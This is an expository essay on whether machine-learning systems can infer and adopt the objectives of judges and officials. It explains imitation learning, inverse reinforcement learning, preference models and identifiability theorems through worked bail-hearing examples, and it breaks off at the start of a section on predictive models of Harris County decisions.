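# Can learned systems represent the goals and motives of judges and officials, and adopt them as objectives?

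## What it means to represent a decision-maker's goals, and to adopt them

Courts and public agencies keep records of their decisions, such as who got bail or parole, which visa applications failed, and how money was allocated. Engineers can train a machine-learning system on those records to predict the next decision. It is less clear whether such a system also represents what the judge or official was trying to achieve, and even less clear what follows if someone gives the system that aim as its own objective. Part of the confusion comes from using words like "goals", "values" and "preferences" to mean several different things, all of which are present in a single bail hearing.

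At a bail hearing, a judge, magistrate or hearing officer decides whether a person charged with a crime will wait for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. The judge has a file with the charge and the criminal history, and in some places a risk score. In Chicago this is the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest or charge (WTTW News, *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk*, 2026). The judge often rules very fast. *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith, 2026) recounts federal court findings that in Harris County, Texas, up to forty-five arrestees went before a hearing officer by video, one after another, at one to two minutes each.

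Little of a judge's thinking is recorded. Smith notes that most American bail rulings are brief oral pronouncements. English law requires reasons tied to the facts of the case, but observers at 742 hearings for JUSTICE's *Remand Decision-Making in the Magistrates' Court* (2023) rarely heard any. According to The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, four out of five decisions to jail a defendant or impose conditions fell short of this requirement. In bond court observations of 54 Illinois cases, prosecutors mentioned the current charge in 91 percent of cases, while judges seldom explained their decisions. Even the judge's name can be missing from the statistics. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5249* (2026), a bill that Representative Dan Ugaste introduced in February, would add it to the state's quarterly pretrial data.

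A learning system is left with a table of the facts and decision in each case. The table may also show whether released defendants came back to court. It cannot show whether detained defendants would have come back, a gap that statisticians call *selective labels*.

### What lies behind a decision

A judge's *decision rule* maps the facts of a case to a decision, regardless of the judge's reasons. A *belief* is what the judge takes to be true of the case, such as how likely the defendant is to miss court. An *objective* is what the judge is trying to achieve, expressed as a quantity to maximize or minimize.

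An invented example shows how judges with different goals can make the same decisions. Let p be the judge's estimate of the chance that the defendant, if released, will miss court, and suppose the judge counts one missed appearance as w times as bad as one detention. Release then has an expected harm of p × w and detention a harm of 1, so a judge who wants to minimize harm detains whenever p is greater than 1/w. Judge A has w = 4 and detains above 25 percent, while Judge B has w = 10 and detains above 10 percent. But suppose A's estimates are also two and a half times as high as B's. A defendant whom B puts at 12 percent looks like 30 percent to A, and both detain. They decide every case alike, so no one could tell them apart from ordinary bail records, however many there were. If both then adopt a reliable estimate that the next defendant has a 20 percent chance of missing court, A releases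 the defendant and B detains.

Two judges can share a decision rule but differ in both beliefs and objectives, or share an objective but follow different rules because one of them misjudges the risks. Researchers have tried to separate beliefs from objectives in bail data by using *quasi-random assignment*, where a rota or chance sends cases to judges, making their caseloads comparable. The same distinction applies outside courts. An official who divides a budget has beliefs about what each programme will do, and also has *welfare weights*, which describe how much a gain to one person counts relative to the same gain to another.

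A *motive* is the consideration that actually moved the decision-maker, whether or not it was stated or lawful. Judges with the same objective can have different motives. For example, two judges may both try to reduce missed court appearances, one out of concern for victims awaiting trial and the other out of concern for the next election. The *stated reason* is the justification given in the opinion, form or interview, and both judges can give "flight risk" as their only stated reason.

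The last category is *institutional values*, the purposes and constraints that bind an institution through statute, precedent, procedure and public commitment. The English Bail Act starts from a presumption of release and lists exceptions, including substantial grounds for believing that the defendant would fail to surrender, commit an offence or interfere with a witness. A court may also keep defendants in custody for their own protection. These provisions serve several purposes, and the Act does not specify how to weigh them against each other.

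Harris County's bail hearings show how hard it can be to infer an official's motives from the law and the official's decisions. Texas law told hearing officers to weigh the defendant's ability to pay and to avoid using bail as "an instrument of oppression". The county also had a schedule of bail amounts by offence. On the figures Smith cites, hearing officers in 2015 went below the schedule in 7.2 percent of cases and above it in 10.7 percent, so they followed it in about 82 percent. A system could match most of those decisions by storing the schedule. One officer may have followed it because he thought it fair and another because he wanted to get through the morning, but both were bound by the same statute and the stored schedule would match the decisions of either.

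### Three ways to fit a system to the record

*Imitation learning* trains a system to reproduce recorded decisions without inferring why anyone made them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, behaviour cloning. The engineer collects pairs of situation and action, chooses a model with adjustable parameters, and defines a loss that measures how far the model's output is from the recorded action. The engineer then adjusts the parameters until the loss is small, and the system stores the resulting decision rule.

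A cloned system can fail when the situation is new. Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that must cross a city quickly and learns from an expert's routes. The robot learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but can fail at an intersection the expert never visited. Small errors also accumulate, since each wrong turn takes the robot further from the streets in its training data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes more generally that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations covered the situations that come up.

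Errors have less chance to compound in bail, because a bail system makes roughly one decision per defendant. But the law can change after the system is trained. Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023, and its judges now rule on prosecutors' petitions to detain. A system trained to imitate judges in the older hearings would still produce dollar amounts, which Illinois judges can no longer set.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to get past this by inferring, from behaviour, the objective that would make the behaviour sensible. (Reinforcement learning itself runs the other way: the designer supplies a *reward function*, the numerical form of an objective, and the system searches for behaviour that scores well on it.) In the common linear version the analyst lists features of what happens, which for bail might be missed appearances, new offences and days in jail, and looks for a weight on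 each. Write μ for the expected totals of those features under a given way of deciding. The weights w must then satisfy

w · μ(expert) ≥ w · μ(any alternative),

so that the expert's behaviour scores at least as well as anything else the expert could have done. As Gammelli and colleagues point out, setting every weight to zero satisfies this perfectly and means nothing, and many non-trivial weightings pass as well. Algorithms therefore add a tie-breaker. Some look for the weights under which the expert beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Others choose the least committal distribution of behaviour that still matches the expert's feature totals.

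The same chapter shows that if the reward is linear in the chosen features, a system whose feature totals are close to the expert's will also perform close to the expert under the expert's true weights, whatever those weights are. That is enough for an engineer who only wants results as good as the expert's. But the match reveals little about what the expert was trying to achieve, because it doesn't depend on having found the right weights.

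This second kind of system stores an objective, so it can make a new plan in a new situation. The city-driving robot may have learned to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which it can apply on streets the expert never used. A bail system with weights on jail days and missed appearances could likewise rank the options under a new statute. But this works only if two conditions hold.

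The first concerns how the expert gets from aims and beliefs to actions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that the inference requires knowing this relationship, the "model of behavior". A false assumption about it is called *misspecification*. If judge B's lower risk estimates are the accurate ones, an analyst who wrongly assumes that judge A's are accurate will see A detaining everyone whose real risk exceeds 10 percent and conclude that w = 10, when it is actually 4. The analyst has mistaken A's overestimates of risk for severity, and a machine that combines the inferred weight with accurate risk estimates will detain people whom A would have released if A had known their real risk.

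The other condition is that the data narrow the objective down far enough. An objective is *identifiable* if enough data would fix it uniquely, and partly identifiable if the data would only narrow it to a set. Theorists have proved that behaviour alone generally narrows it only to a set. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that demonstrations from one fixed environment leave an ambiguity specific to that environment, so rewards that agree on all the old cases may disagree on a new one. Some methods pick one member of the set, while others aim to do well on average across it. Either way, the system's behaviour in an unfamiliar case depends partly on the analyst's choice as well as on the judge's record.

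The third approach leaves the judge's decisions alone and asks people to compare outcomes. A researcher might describe two months in the life of a court, one with more people in jail and one with more missed appearances, and ask which is better. The usual model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each outcome a score s and sets the probability that a person prefers X to Y at

1 / (1 + e^−(s(X) − s(Y))).

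Two outcomes with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an outcome that leads by one point has about a 73 percent chance. Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded answers likely. Developers of chat assistants have widely used the same method to compare pairs of replies instead of outcomes.

Such a system learns to score outcomes. Because each question describes the outcome, people can answer without guessing at risks, so their beliefs mostly don't affect their answers. The system then needs a separate forecast of which decision leads to which outcome. In a new case, it will rank the options sensibly if the outcomes resemble ones that people compared. Otherwise, it extrapolates like any other fitted model. The objective it learns may not be a judge's, since the raters may not be judges, and even a judge's answers to a questionnaire are closer to stated reasons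 than to motives.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. (2023) named the general form of this problem in *The Inversion Problem*. They observe that many algorithms predict behaviour, while the people who use them hope to identify a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement. The data contain only the behaviour, so inferring the mental state requires "inverting" the process that produced it. Sonar similarly turns the return time of a sound wave into a distance, which works only because physicists know how sound travels in water.

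Recommender systems are one of their two main examples. A social media feed ranks posts by predicting what the user will engage with, but people click on things they would not choose to see on reflection. They cite an audit of Facebook, which found that Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after controlling for the user's interest in the content. When asked, the same users valued both groups' posts about equally. The audit did not find this pattern in "People You May Know", where users choose more deliberately. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results suggest that haste is the cause, but they don't show what any particular user wanted.

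The other example is an X-ray system, which developers usually train on what radiologists said about past images because an independent check on the patient's true condition is rarely available. The hospital wants the radiologists' expertise, but the system learns to reproduce their readings, including those from the end of the day, when errors may be as much as 25 percent more common. A radiologist who has seen several clear images in a row may also feel that a positive one is due. Kleinberg et al. know of no medical system that corrects for fatigue, and say that developers typically do not record how long the radiologist had been working. They include judges in the same list of experts, but concede that they have no direct evidence, like that from the Facebook audit, that automating expertise causes harm.

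In their view, collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because it only improves predictions of behaviour. They suggest comparing hasty behaviours with deliberate ones, and asking a small sample of people what they want, then using the answers to interpret the large dataset. They accept that the result may be a range rather than a single estimate.

The problem is harder for courts than those examples suggest, because a model must recover at least three hidden things: the judge's belief, objective and motive. Correcting for tiredness helps with none of them if the judge was alert and acted on a motive the law forbids. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of how researchers model travellers, shows how large the difficulty is even in a much simpler setting. A driver who avoids a toll road may dislike the price, have a school run to make, lack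 information or be avoiding traffic, or the GPS record may have a gap. A flexible enough reward function can absorb all of these explanations, and the result will look like the driver's taste.

### Four claims

The claim that a system has learned a judge's values may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

Representing a decision-maker's goals may mean only that the system predicts their decisions. This can be tested by holding back some cases and seeing how often the system gets them right, a test the Harris County price list would pass. Tran and colleagues, who grade studies by what each can support, treat such success as evidence only about the same population under the same conditions.

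A stronger claim is that the system recovers a decision-maker's aims. To support this claim, Tran and colleagues ask for interventions, or for artificial data in which the researcher knows the true objective. The example of A and B shows why, since the two judges decide differently only once their information changes. The claim doesn't require near-perfect prediction. An analyst could identify a judge's objective correctly and still mispredict many decisions because the judge was tired or inconsistent.

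A further claim is that the system pursues those aims itself. A lawyer's software might model a particular judge's aims very well and use that model to advise on how to argue. Such software represents the judge's objective without adopting it. A system adopts an objective when the objective governs its own choices. Changing the objective's weights would then change what the system does, and the system would take actions no judge ever took if they scored higher. The *learned objective* is the one the system has after fitting, which may differ from the one its designers believed they had recovered.

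Finally, someone may claim that these are the aims the institution should want pursued. An accurate model of the judge cannot settle that claim. Kleinberg et al. mention baseball umpires, who call a squat oval strike zone although the rule book prescribes a rectangle, so a robot trained on their calls would enforce the oval. The rule book is enough to correct this error, without knowing what the umpires were thinking. Bail law is less precise, but it also sets standards that don't depend on what judges do. The glossary of a court-watching report by the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice (2026), a group that campaigns on pretrial detention, ties flight to a "future intent to evade prosecution". A system that learned to minimise missed appearances might have identified Illinois judges' aim correctly and might pursue it efficiently, but it would still treat a defendant who forgot the date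 the same as one who left the state.

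## Theory: what decisions alone can reveal about aims

### One record, two readings

A judge who rules on bail can make two kinds of mistake. Jailing a defendant who would have come back to court has a cost, d, and releasing one who then fails to appear has a cost, m. If the judge puts the chance of a missed appearance at p, release has an expected cost of p × m and detention an expected cost of (1 − p) × d. A judge who wants to keep costs down therefore detains whenever

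p > d / (d + m).

(With judges A and B, every detention had the same cost. Here detention costs something only when it was needless.)

Suppose an analyst has records of thousands of one judge's cases and knows every defendant's true risk of missing court, even for those who were jailed and never had the chance to miss it. No court keeps records this good. The judge detained everyone whose true risk was above 0.4 and released everyone whose risk was below it.

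If the judge's beliefs are accurate, then d / (d + m) = 0.4 and m = 1.5d. If the judge instead halves every risk, a defendant at the margin seems to have a risk of 0.2, so d / (d + m) = 0.2 and m = 4d. An accurate judge who thinks a missed appearance is one and a half times as bad as a needless detention therefore rules identically in every case to a judge who halves every risk and thinks it is four times as bad.

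The difference affects decisions when a machine adopts the objective and combines it with accurate risk estimates. Suppose d = 1 and a defendant has a 0.3 chance of missing court. If m = 1.5, the expected loss is 0.45 from release and 0.7 from detention, so the machine releases. If m = 4, the expected loss from release rises to 1.2, so the machine detains. Detention is right if the judge really does halve risks, because the judge would have ordered it too with better information. If the judge's estimates were already accurate, the machine detains people because it gives missed court dates more weight than the judge did.

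More cases of the same kind would not determine m/d. If the judge perceives k times the true risk, the threshold of 0.4 implies m/d = 2.5/k − 1, which can take any positive value depending on k. For example, the record is consistent with a judge who minds a missed appearance ten times as much as a needless detention but perceives only about 23 percent of the true risk.

Real judges are inconsistent, but that doesn't let an analyst separate their beliefs from their aims either. Suppose a judge tends to choose the option that seems less bad, and does so more reliably when the difference between the options is large. In the usual model of such noise, the log-odds of detention are β × [(d + m) × k × p − d], where β measures consistency. Plotted against the true risk p, this is a straight line whose slope and intercept give the analyst two numbers, but there are three unknowns: βd, βm and k. Economists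 who try to separate beliefs from aims in real bail data need something beyond the rulings, such as the random assignment of cases to judges.

### Ambiguities that theorists knew already

Theorists of inverse reinforcement learning had already found other ways for different objectives to produce the same behaviour, some of them harmless. Amin and Singh (2016) sorted these by cause in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An objective that rewards everything equally fits any record, just as all-zero weights do. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change what an agent should do. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The weights in the bail example can also be rescaled, which is why the analyst could set d to 1. Amin and Singh regard this kind of ambiguity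 as largely a matter of units.

Amin and Singh treat another ambiguity as more serious. A single *environment*, meaning the rules that determine what each action leads to, may be too limited to distinguish two different objectives. A researcher can reduce this ambiguity by watching the same agent in other environments, as a psychologist might put one mouse through several mazes. They prove that a researcher who can design the environments needs only a few to recover as much of the objective as anyone could. Their proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment.

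When decisions come in sequence, *reward shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999, can also change an objective without changing the best decisions. For example, a parole board's objective could include an imaginary bonus that is added whenever a prisoner enters supervision and taken back, adjusted for the passage of time, whenever the prisoner leaves. The board's best decisions stay the same because the bonus cancels out over the life of a case.

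Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that fits a given decision rule, for an agent who chooses better actions more often but not always:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, λ measures how noisy the choices are, γ is the weight on the next period relative to this one, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that a leads from s to s′. The sum runs over every possible next situation s′. The function v is the long-run value of being in each situation, and it can take any values. With n situations and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the decision rule supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation add up to one. That leaves n unknowns, or a thousand if there are a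 thousand types of case with two possible rulings each.

If v is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is just λ times the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. A judge's inferred aim would then be simply to rule as the judge already does. Rawat and Rust (2026) warn in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices, that this estimate fits the behaviour perfectly but still differs from the true reward.

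Bail is close to a one-off decision, so the future term drops out of the formula and v becomes a bonus for having drawn a certain type of case. The judge receives this bonus whatever the ruling, so it doesn't affect the choice between detention and release. The analyst recovers the net appeal of detention in each type of case. In the threshold example, that is (d + m) × p − d, in which the judge's belief, p, is already multiplied by the judge's costs. The theorems so far offer no way to separate the belief from the costs, because they assume that the analyst knows what the agent expects to follow from each action.

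### Inferring aims and rationality together

Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They asked what an analyst can learn when both the agent's aims and its rationality are unknown. In their set-up, a *planner* containing all of the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs turns a reward function into a decision rule. In the bail example, halving the risks is part of the planner, while d and m are part of the reward function. The analyst knows the decision rule π perfectly and wants to split it into a planner P and a reward function R such that P(R) = π.

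Their opening theorem is that for every decision rule π and every reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. To prove this, let P be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then P(R) = π for every R, so the behaviour places no restriction on the reward function.

They measure how bad a wrong choice is by its *regret*, the gap between what a machine achieves under the true reward function and the best it could have achieved. Using a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for corrupted reward signals, they show that whatever the machine does, some reward function fits the observed behaviour and gives the machine at least half of the largest possible regret. The proof uses symmetry. Let R be the reward function for which the best and worst decision rules differ most in the reward they achieve, and let D be that difference. Suppose the machine's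 rule falls short of the best by x. Under −R the best and worst rules change places, so the same rule falls short by D − x. Either x or D − x is at least D/2, and the observed behaviour fits both R and −R.

The usual defence against results like this is to prefer simple explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists choose a smooth one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this defence fails here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them, known as *Kolmogorov complexity*. They then construct three degenerate pairs that fit any behaviour whatever:

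- a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else;
- the same pair with both signs reversed, which describes an agent who dislikes doing what π prescribes and always does what it likes least.

The three degenerate pairs are simple because each can be built from the shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour. Running that program's planner on its reward function gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three. Each is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation available, so favouring simple explanations does not rule them out.

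Similarly, adding two minus signs to a sensible pair produces a pair of about the same length with the opposite aims. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a judge who wants defendants to return to court from one who wants them to abscond but consistently makes decisions that work against that aim.

### How far the theorems reach

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest. The argument also needs the sensible pair to be longer than these, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but support only informally. A full account of a person's biases would have to include, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. These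 observations suggest that a sensible pair contains a great deal of information that the behaviour does not.

A slightly longer program can get much less weight. If each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, a pair ten bits shorter than another is favored by about a thousand to one. This helps little with mirror-image pairs, because program length also depends on the programming language. The choice of language could determine which pair is shorter, and that choice is no evidence about the judge.

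In practice, people who study courts make more assumptions than the theorems allow. An analyst can reasonably assume that judges prefer defendants to appear in court, which rules out the reversed pair and the worst-case regret that depends on it. This assumption does not settle the threshold example, because d and m are positive whether the judge is accurate or halves every risk, and the dispute is about their size.

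The two degenerate pairs without reversed signs are also less absurd when applied to court officials than they seem in the abstract. A Harris County hearing officer who followed the bail schedule to get through the morning resembles a planner that ignores its reward function. An officer who believed the schedule should be followed regardless of the consequences resembles an agent whose only reward is compliance. An analyst who rules out both pairs in advance assumes that the officer weighed consequences, which is part of what the analyst wanted to find out.

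Armstrong and Mindermann note that people infer each other's aims all the time and often agree. The two conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that nobody could have got these from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. The replies to their result are mostly proposals about which assumptions to make.

### Assuming a model of the judge

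The most common reply is to assume a model of how the agent's aims produce its actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three standard models. In the strictest, the agent always acts optimally. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, the agent takes better actions more often, and a parameter sets how much more often. The third model is similar, but the agent also accounts for its own randomness when it plans. Such an agent might choose a direct train over a slightly faster route on which it could miss a connection.

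Economists usually add *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's beliefs match the real frequencies. In the bail example, this leaves only m = 1.5d. Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption that is easy to make without noticing. Newer methods don't explicitly model what follows from each action, but they still implicitly assume that the agent's expectations were correct.

Conversely, an analyst who knows the objective can infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what servers believed about their chances with each type of serve. Courts have no such given payoffs, because no bail law specifies how bad a missed appearance is relative to a needless detention. If a statute declared a missed appearance one and a half times as bad,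 the threshold of 0.4 would show that the judge's risk estimates were accurate.

The analyst can also use a reference action, or *anchor*, whose reward is known in every situation. If the analyst also knows the agent's beliefs and how heavily the agent discounts the future, the agent's choices determine all the other rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues modelled readers of serial fiction. The anchor is stopping, which a reader can always do. The study sets the value of stopping to zero, which seems fair.

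A false anchor causes errors that can't be detected in the data. If d = 1 and m = 1.5, then for an accurate judge and a defendant whose risk is 0.6, release has an expected cost of 0.9 and detention 0.4. The judge's choices reveal only the gap of 0.5 in favour of detention, so an analyst who treats release as the zero point will record detention as a gain of 0.5. The fitted model still predicts every choice between release and detention correctly. But if the county then introduces an escort service that guarantees attendance at a cost of 0.3, the judge would use it, since 0.3 is less than 0.4. The model scores the escort service as a loss of 0.3 and detention as a gain of 0.5, so it selects detention.

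A true anchor is hard to find in a bail court. Neither release nor detention has a known value, and the judge can't abandon the case the way a reader can abandon a story. A court that chooses which appeals to hear comes closer because it can refuse a case, but refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in force, and the judges may care about that.

### Several judges or several courts

Other theorists look for more variety in the data. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward function is identifiable up to an added constant if the analyst observes the same objective under two different discount rates, or in two environments that differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) provides a test that a computer can run to check whether the environments differ enough. In this setting, two experts share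 one unknown reward function, and each has their own unknown v. Expressing the reward function in terms of each expert's behaviour and v, then setting the two expressions equal, gives linear equations in the two v's.

With |S| situations there are 2|S| unknowns. One of these stays free, because adding a constant to the reward function does not change behaviour. So the reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of the system has rank 2|S| − 1. If each situation allows only two rulings, there are as many equations as unknowns, so at most one equation can be redundant if the reward function is to be identified. The corresponding condition is easier to meet if the analyst assumes that the reward depends on a few listed features, such as days in jail and missed appearances.

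The same paper also shows that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward function if some part of the situation changes regardless of what the expert does, like the weather or the stock market. An agent may strongly like or dislike such a thing without being able to act on it. In a court, the flow of new arrests might be like this. A judge may hate busy Mondays, but if rulings have no effect on arrests, no ruling will reveal it, in this court or any other. The gap is harmless as long as a machine with the learned objective can't influence arrests either, but it would matter if the machine also advised the police.

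Variety of this kind does not resolve the ambiguity in the threshold example. Suppose the court starts sending text-message reminders, which halve every defendant's true risk. An accurate judge takes this into account and still detains above a true risk of 0.4. A judge who estimates every risk at half its true value also still detains above a true risk of 0.4. Armstrong and Mindermann argue more generally that the ambiguity they describe, unlike the older ones, may survive observation in many environments.

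To tell the two judges apart, an analyst needs something that changes their beliefs by a known amount. For example, if both came to trust an accurate printed risk score, the accurate judge's threshold would stay at 0.4 and the other's would fall to 0.2. Observing several judges who share an objective and differ in their beliefs would also help, but only if the analyst knew something about the size of each judge's errors.

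### Reporting a range of objectives

An analyst who can't identify a single reward function may still be able to rule some out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this using several imperfect demonstrators. The method starts with a declared upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The analyst then keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's shortfall is within their limit.

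Each new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator has a small enough limit and does things that no earlier one did. Kim and colleagues also prove that the set can come close to the right one without any near-optimal demonstrator, as long as the demonstrators together show a wide enough range of behaviour. Two older approaches, which fit a single reward function to everybody's behaviour, can keep a fixed error in cases where the new method's error shrinks towards zero. Kim and colleagues' experiments, in a small grid world and in the fine-tuning of a language model, agree with the theory. But a reward function that assigns the same reward to everything always stays in the set, as Amin and Singh would have predicted, so the analyst needs a further rule to avoid picking it.

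The same idea works in the threshold example if the judge's errors of belief are limited. Suppose the analyst is sure that the judge's estimate of risk is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the true risk. At the threshold of 0.4, the judge's estimate is then between 0.2 and 0.6, so m is between 0.67d and 4d. A second judge with the same aims and the same limits on error detains above a true risk of 0.3. That judge's estimate at the threshold is between 0.15 and 0.45, so m is between 1.22d and 5.67d. Only values from 1.22d to 4d fit both judges. A machine with accurate risk estimates could then release everyone below 0.2 and detain everyone above 0.45, because all the remaining objectives lead to the same decisions for those defendants. It could leave the rest to a person.

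In economics, Rawat and Rust similarly report that some predictions about a changed policy hold for every objective in the set, so an analyst can make them without knowing which objective is true.

This depends on the declared limits being correct. An engineer might get a robot operator's limits from a skill test. It is less clear where a judge's limits would come from, since nobody can say how far a judge falls short of an unidentified objective. The judges must also share an objective. If the second judge had detained above 0.1, no value of m would have fitted both, and the analyst would have known that something was wrong. With a milder difference in aims, some values of m can still fit both judges, and the analyst could mistake them for evidence about a shared objective.

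### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

Ambiguity matters only if it changes what a machine would do. Skalse and Abate worked out when that happens for each of the three standard models. If the agent really is Boltzmann-rational and the analyst assumes so, enough data narrows the objective down to a family whose members differ only in reward shaping and in how the reward for an action is divided among its possible outcomes, with the expected total unchanged. Every member of the family ranks all possible decision rules in the same order, so a machine given any of them will do as well as if it had the true objective.

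An agent who never errs reveals less. Its decisions show which decision rule best serves its aims, but in all except the simplest environments they don't show how it ranks the others. If a judge always chooses supervised release for a certain type of defendant, the analyst can't tell whether the judge would rather detain that defendant or release them outright, and so can't predict the judge's choice if the supervision programme closes. A judge who sometimes chooses differently reveals more, provided that this happens more often when the options are close in value to the judge, as the Boltzmann model assumes.

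These guarantees hold only in the environment where the learning took place. For defendants with a risk of 0.3, again with d = 1 and m = 1.5, release has an expected loss of 0.45, all of it from missed appearances. An objective that assigns a fixed loss of 0.45 to every such release, whether or not the defendant appears, gives the same expected loss and fits the record equally well. If the courthouse then moves across the county and this group's risk rises to 0.5, the judge expects a loss of 0.5 from detention and 0.75 from release, and so detains them. A machine with the fixed loss still assigns 0.45 to release, so it releases them.

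The guarantees also require the right model of how the agent behaves. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models are robust to some kinds of error, but that even a mild mistake about how heavily the agent discounts the future, or about what follows from each action, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function.

The shaping bonus shows how this can happen. It cancels out over time only if the analyst uses the same discount factor as the agent, and nothing in the agent's behaviour limits its size. Suppose the bonus attached to some situation is 1,000, while the real rewards are around 1. If the analyst's discount factor is wrong by 0.01, an uncancelled 10 remains every time the agent enters that situation, which outweighs the real rewards.

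"Large" has to be defined, because two reward functions can be numerically similar yet favour opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate built a family of distances that ignore harmless differences between reward functions. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward function loses little reward under the other, while a large distance means that the loss could be large. How much trained systems actually lose by optimising a wrong objective is an empirical question.

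Bail looks comparatively safe by this standard. Suppose a judge perceives only 90 percent of the true risk that a defendant will miss a court appearance, but the analyst assumes the judge perceives it accurately. The analyst also assumes that every missed appearance costs m and every needless detention costs d. If the judge detains above a true risk of 0.4, the machine will do the same, although the right threshold given the judge's own costs is 0.36. The machine's threshold is off by about the same percentage as the analyst's assumption about perceived risk. The inferred costs can be off by more. If the judge detains above a true risk of 0.9, the same 10 percent error makes the inferred ratio of m to d less than half the true one, although the machine's threshold is only 0.09 too high.

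This safety depends on assuming that d and m are the same for everyone. A judge may well think it worse when a defendant on a violent charge disappears than when a shoplifter does. If the analyst allows a separate reward for every outcome in every type of case, large rewards that cancel at one level of risk may no longer cancel when the risk estimate is slightly wrong. Parole and probation are even more vulnerable to this error because officials make repeated decisions about the same person, and the discount rate matters too.

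### What a court record could supply

Rawat and Rust conclude that nobody can infer a unique objective from behaviour without strong prior assumptions about rewards and beliefs, and that the resulting predictions depend on assumptions that are hard to verify. They also note that there is little work on inferring the objectives of people who are only partly rational. They still consider the methods useful when the assumptions are roughly right. The largest application they know of learned the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. But recommending a good route doesn't require knowing why drivers like it, so it is a lower standard than recovering a judge's aims.

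A court record could meet some of the conditions. Statutes and court rules define which rulings a judge may make, but the analyst would also need to know which were available in practice. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which a wrong assumption about the available options was sometimes catastrophic for the inference. For example, if a county's supervision programme has no places left, a judge who detains a defendant may look severe when there was no milder alternative to jail.

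The theorems also assume that the analyst knows the judge's decision rule exactly. Ten yes-or-no facts about a defendant make 1,024 types of case, and a single judge may never see many of them. Pooling decisions from several judges fills the gaps, but it requires assuming that the judges share a rule or at least an objective. This assumption is doubtful because judges can disagree about how bad a missed court appearance is.

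Legal reform gives the analyst a second environment, as when Illinois abolished cash bail and the same judges went on ruling under different rules. But the results on several environments hold only if the objective stays fixed, and such a reform partly instructs judges to weigh things differently. Reform may be more useful for testing an objective that has already been inferred. Rawat and Rust describe field experiments in which a model fitted only to the control group correctly predicted how the treated group would behave. Similarly, an analyst could fit an objective to rulings from before a reform and see how well it predicted the rulings afterwards. Accurate predictions would be much better evidence for the objective than a good fit to the old cases, although several objectives might predict the later rulings well.

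The hardest condition to meet is knowing how risky the judge thought the defendants were, because recorded outcomes show only how risky they actually were. A court could fill part of this gap by having judges write down their estimated probability of a missed appearance before each ruling. In the threshold example, these estimates would be enough. If they were around 0.4 for defendants at the margin, m would be about 1.5d, and if they were around 0.2, m would be about 4d. The analyst would still have to assume that the judge acted on the estimate written down.

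## Statistical models that predict what a judge will decide

Harris County's misdemeanour bail hearings have changed since 2015, when hearing officers mostly followed a printed schedule. Under a 2019 court settlement, the county releases most people arrested for misdemeanours without a hearing. Six categories of defendants still go before a magistrate, including people accused of domestic violence and people arrested while awaiting trial for something else. After hearing a prosecutor and a public defender, the magistrate either grants a *personal bond*, which is a promise to return with no advance payment, or sets a *secured bond*, which requires advance payment. A secured bond requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant might flee or endanger the public, but the magistrate decides how to weigh that evidence.

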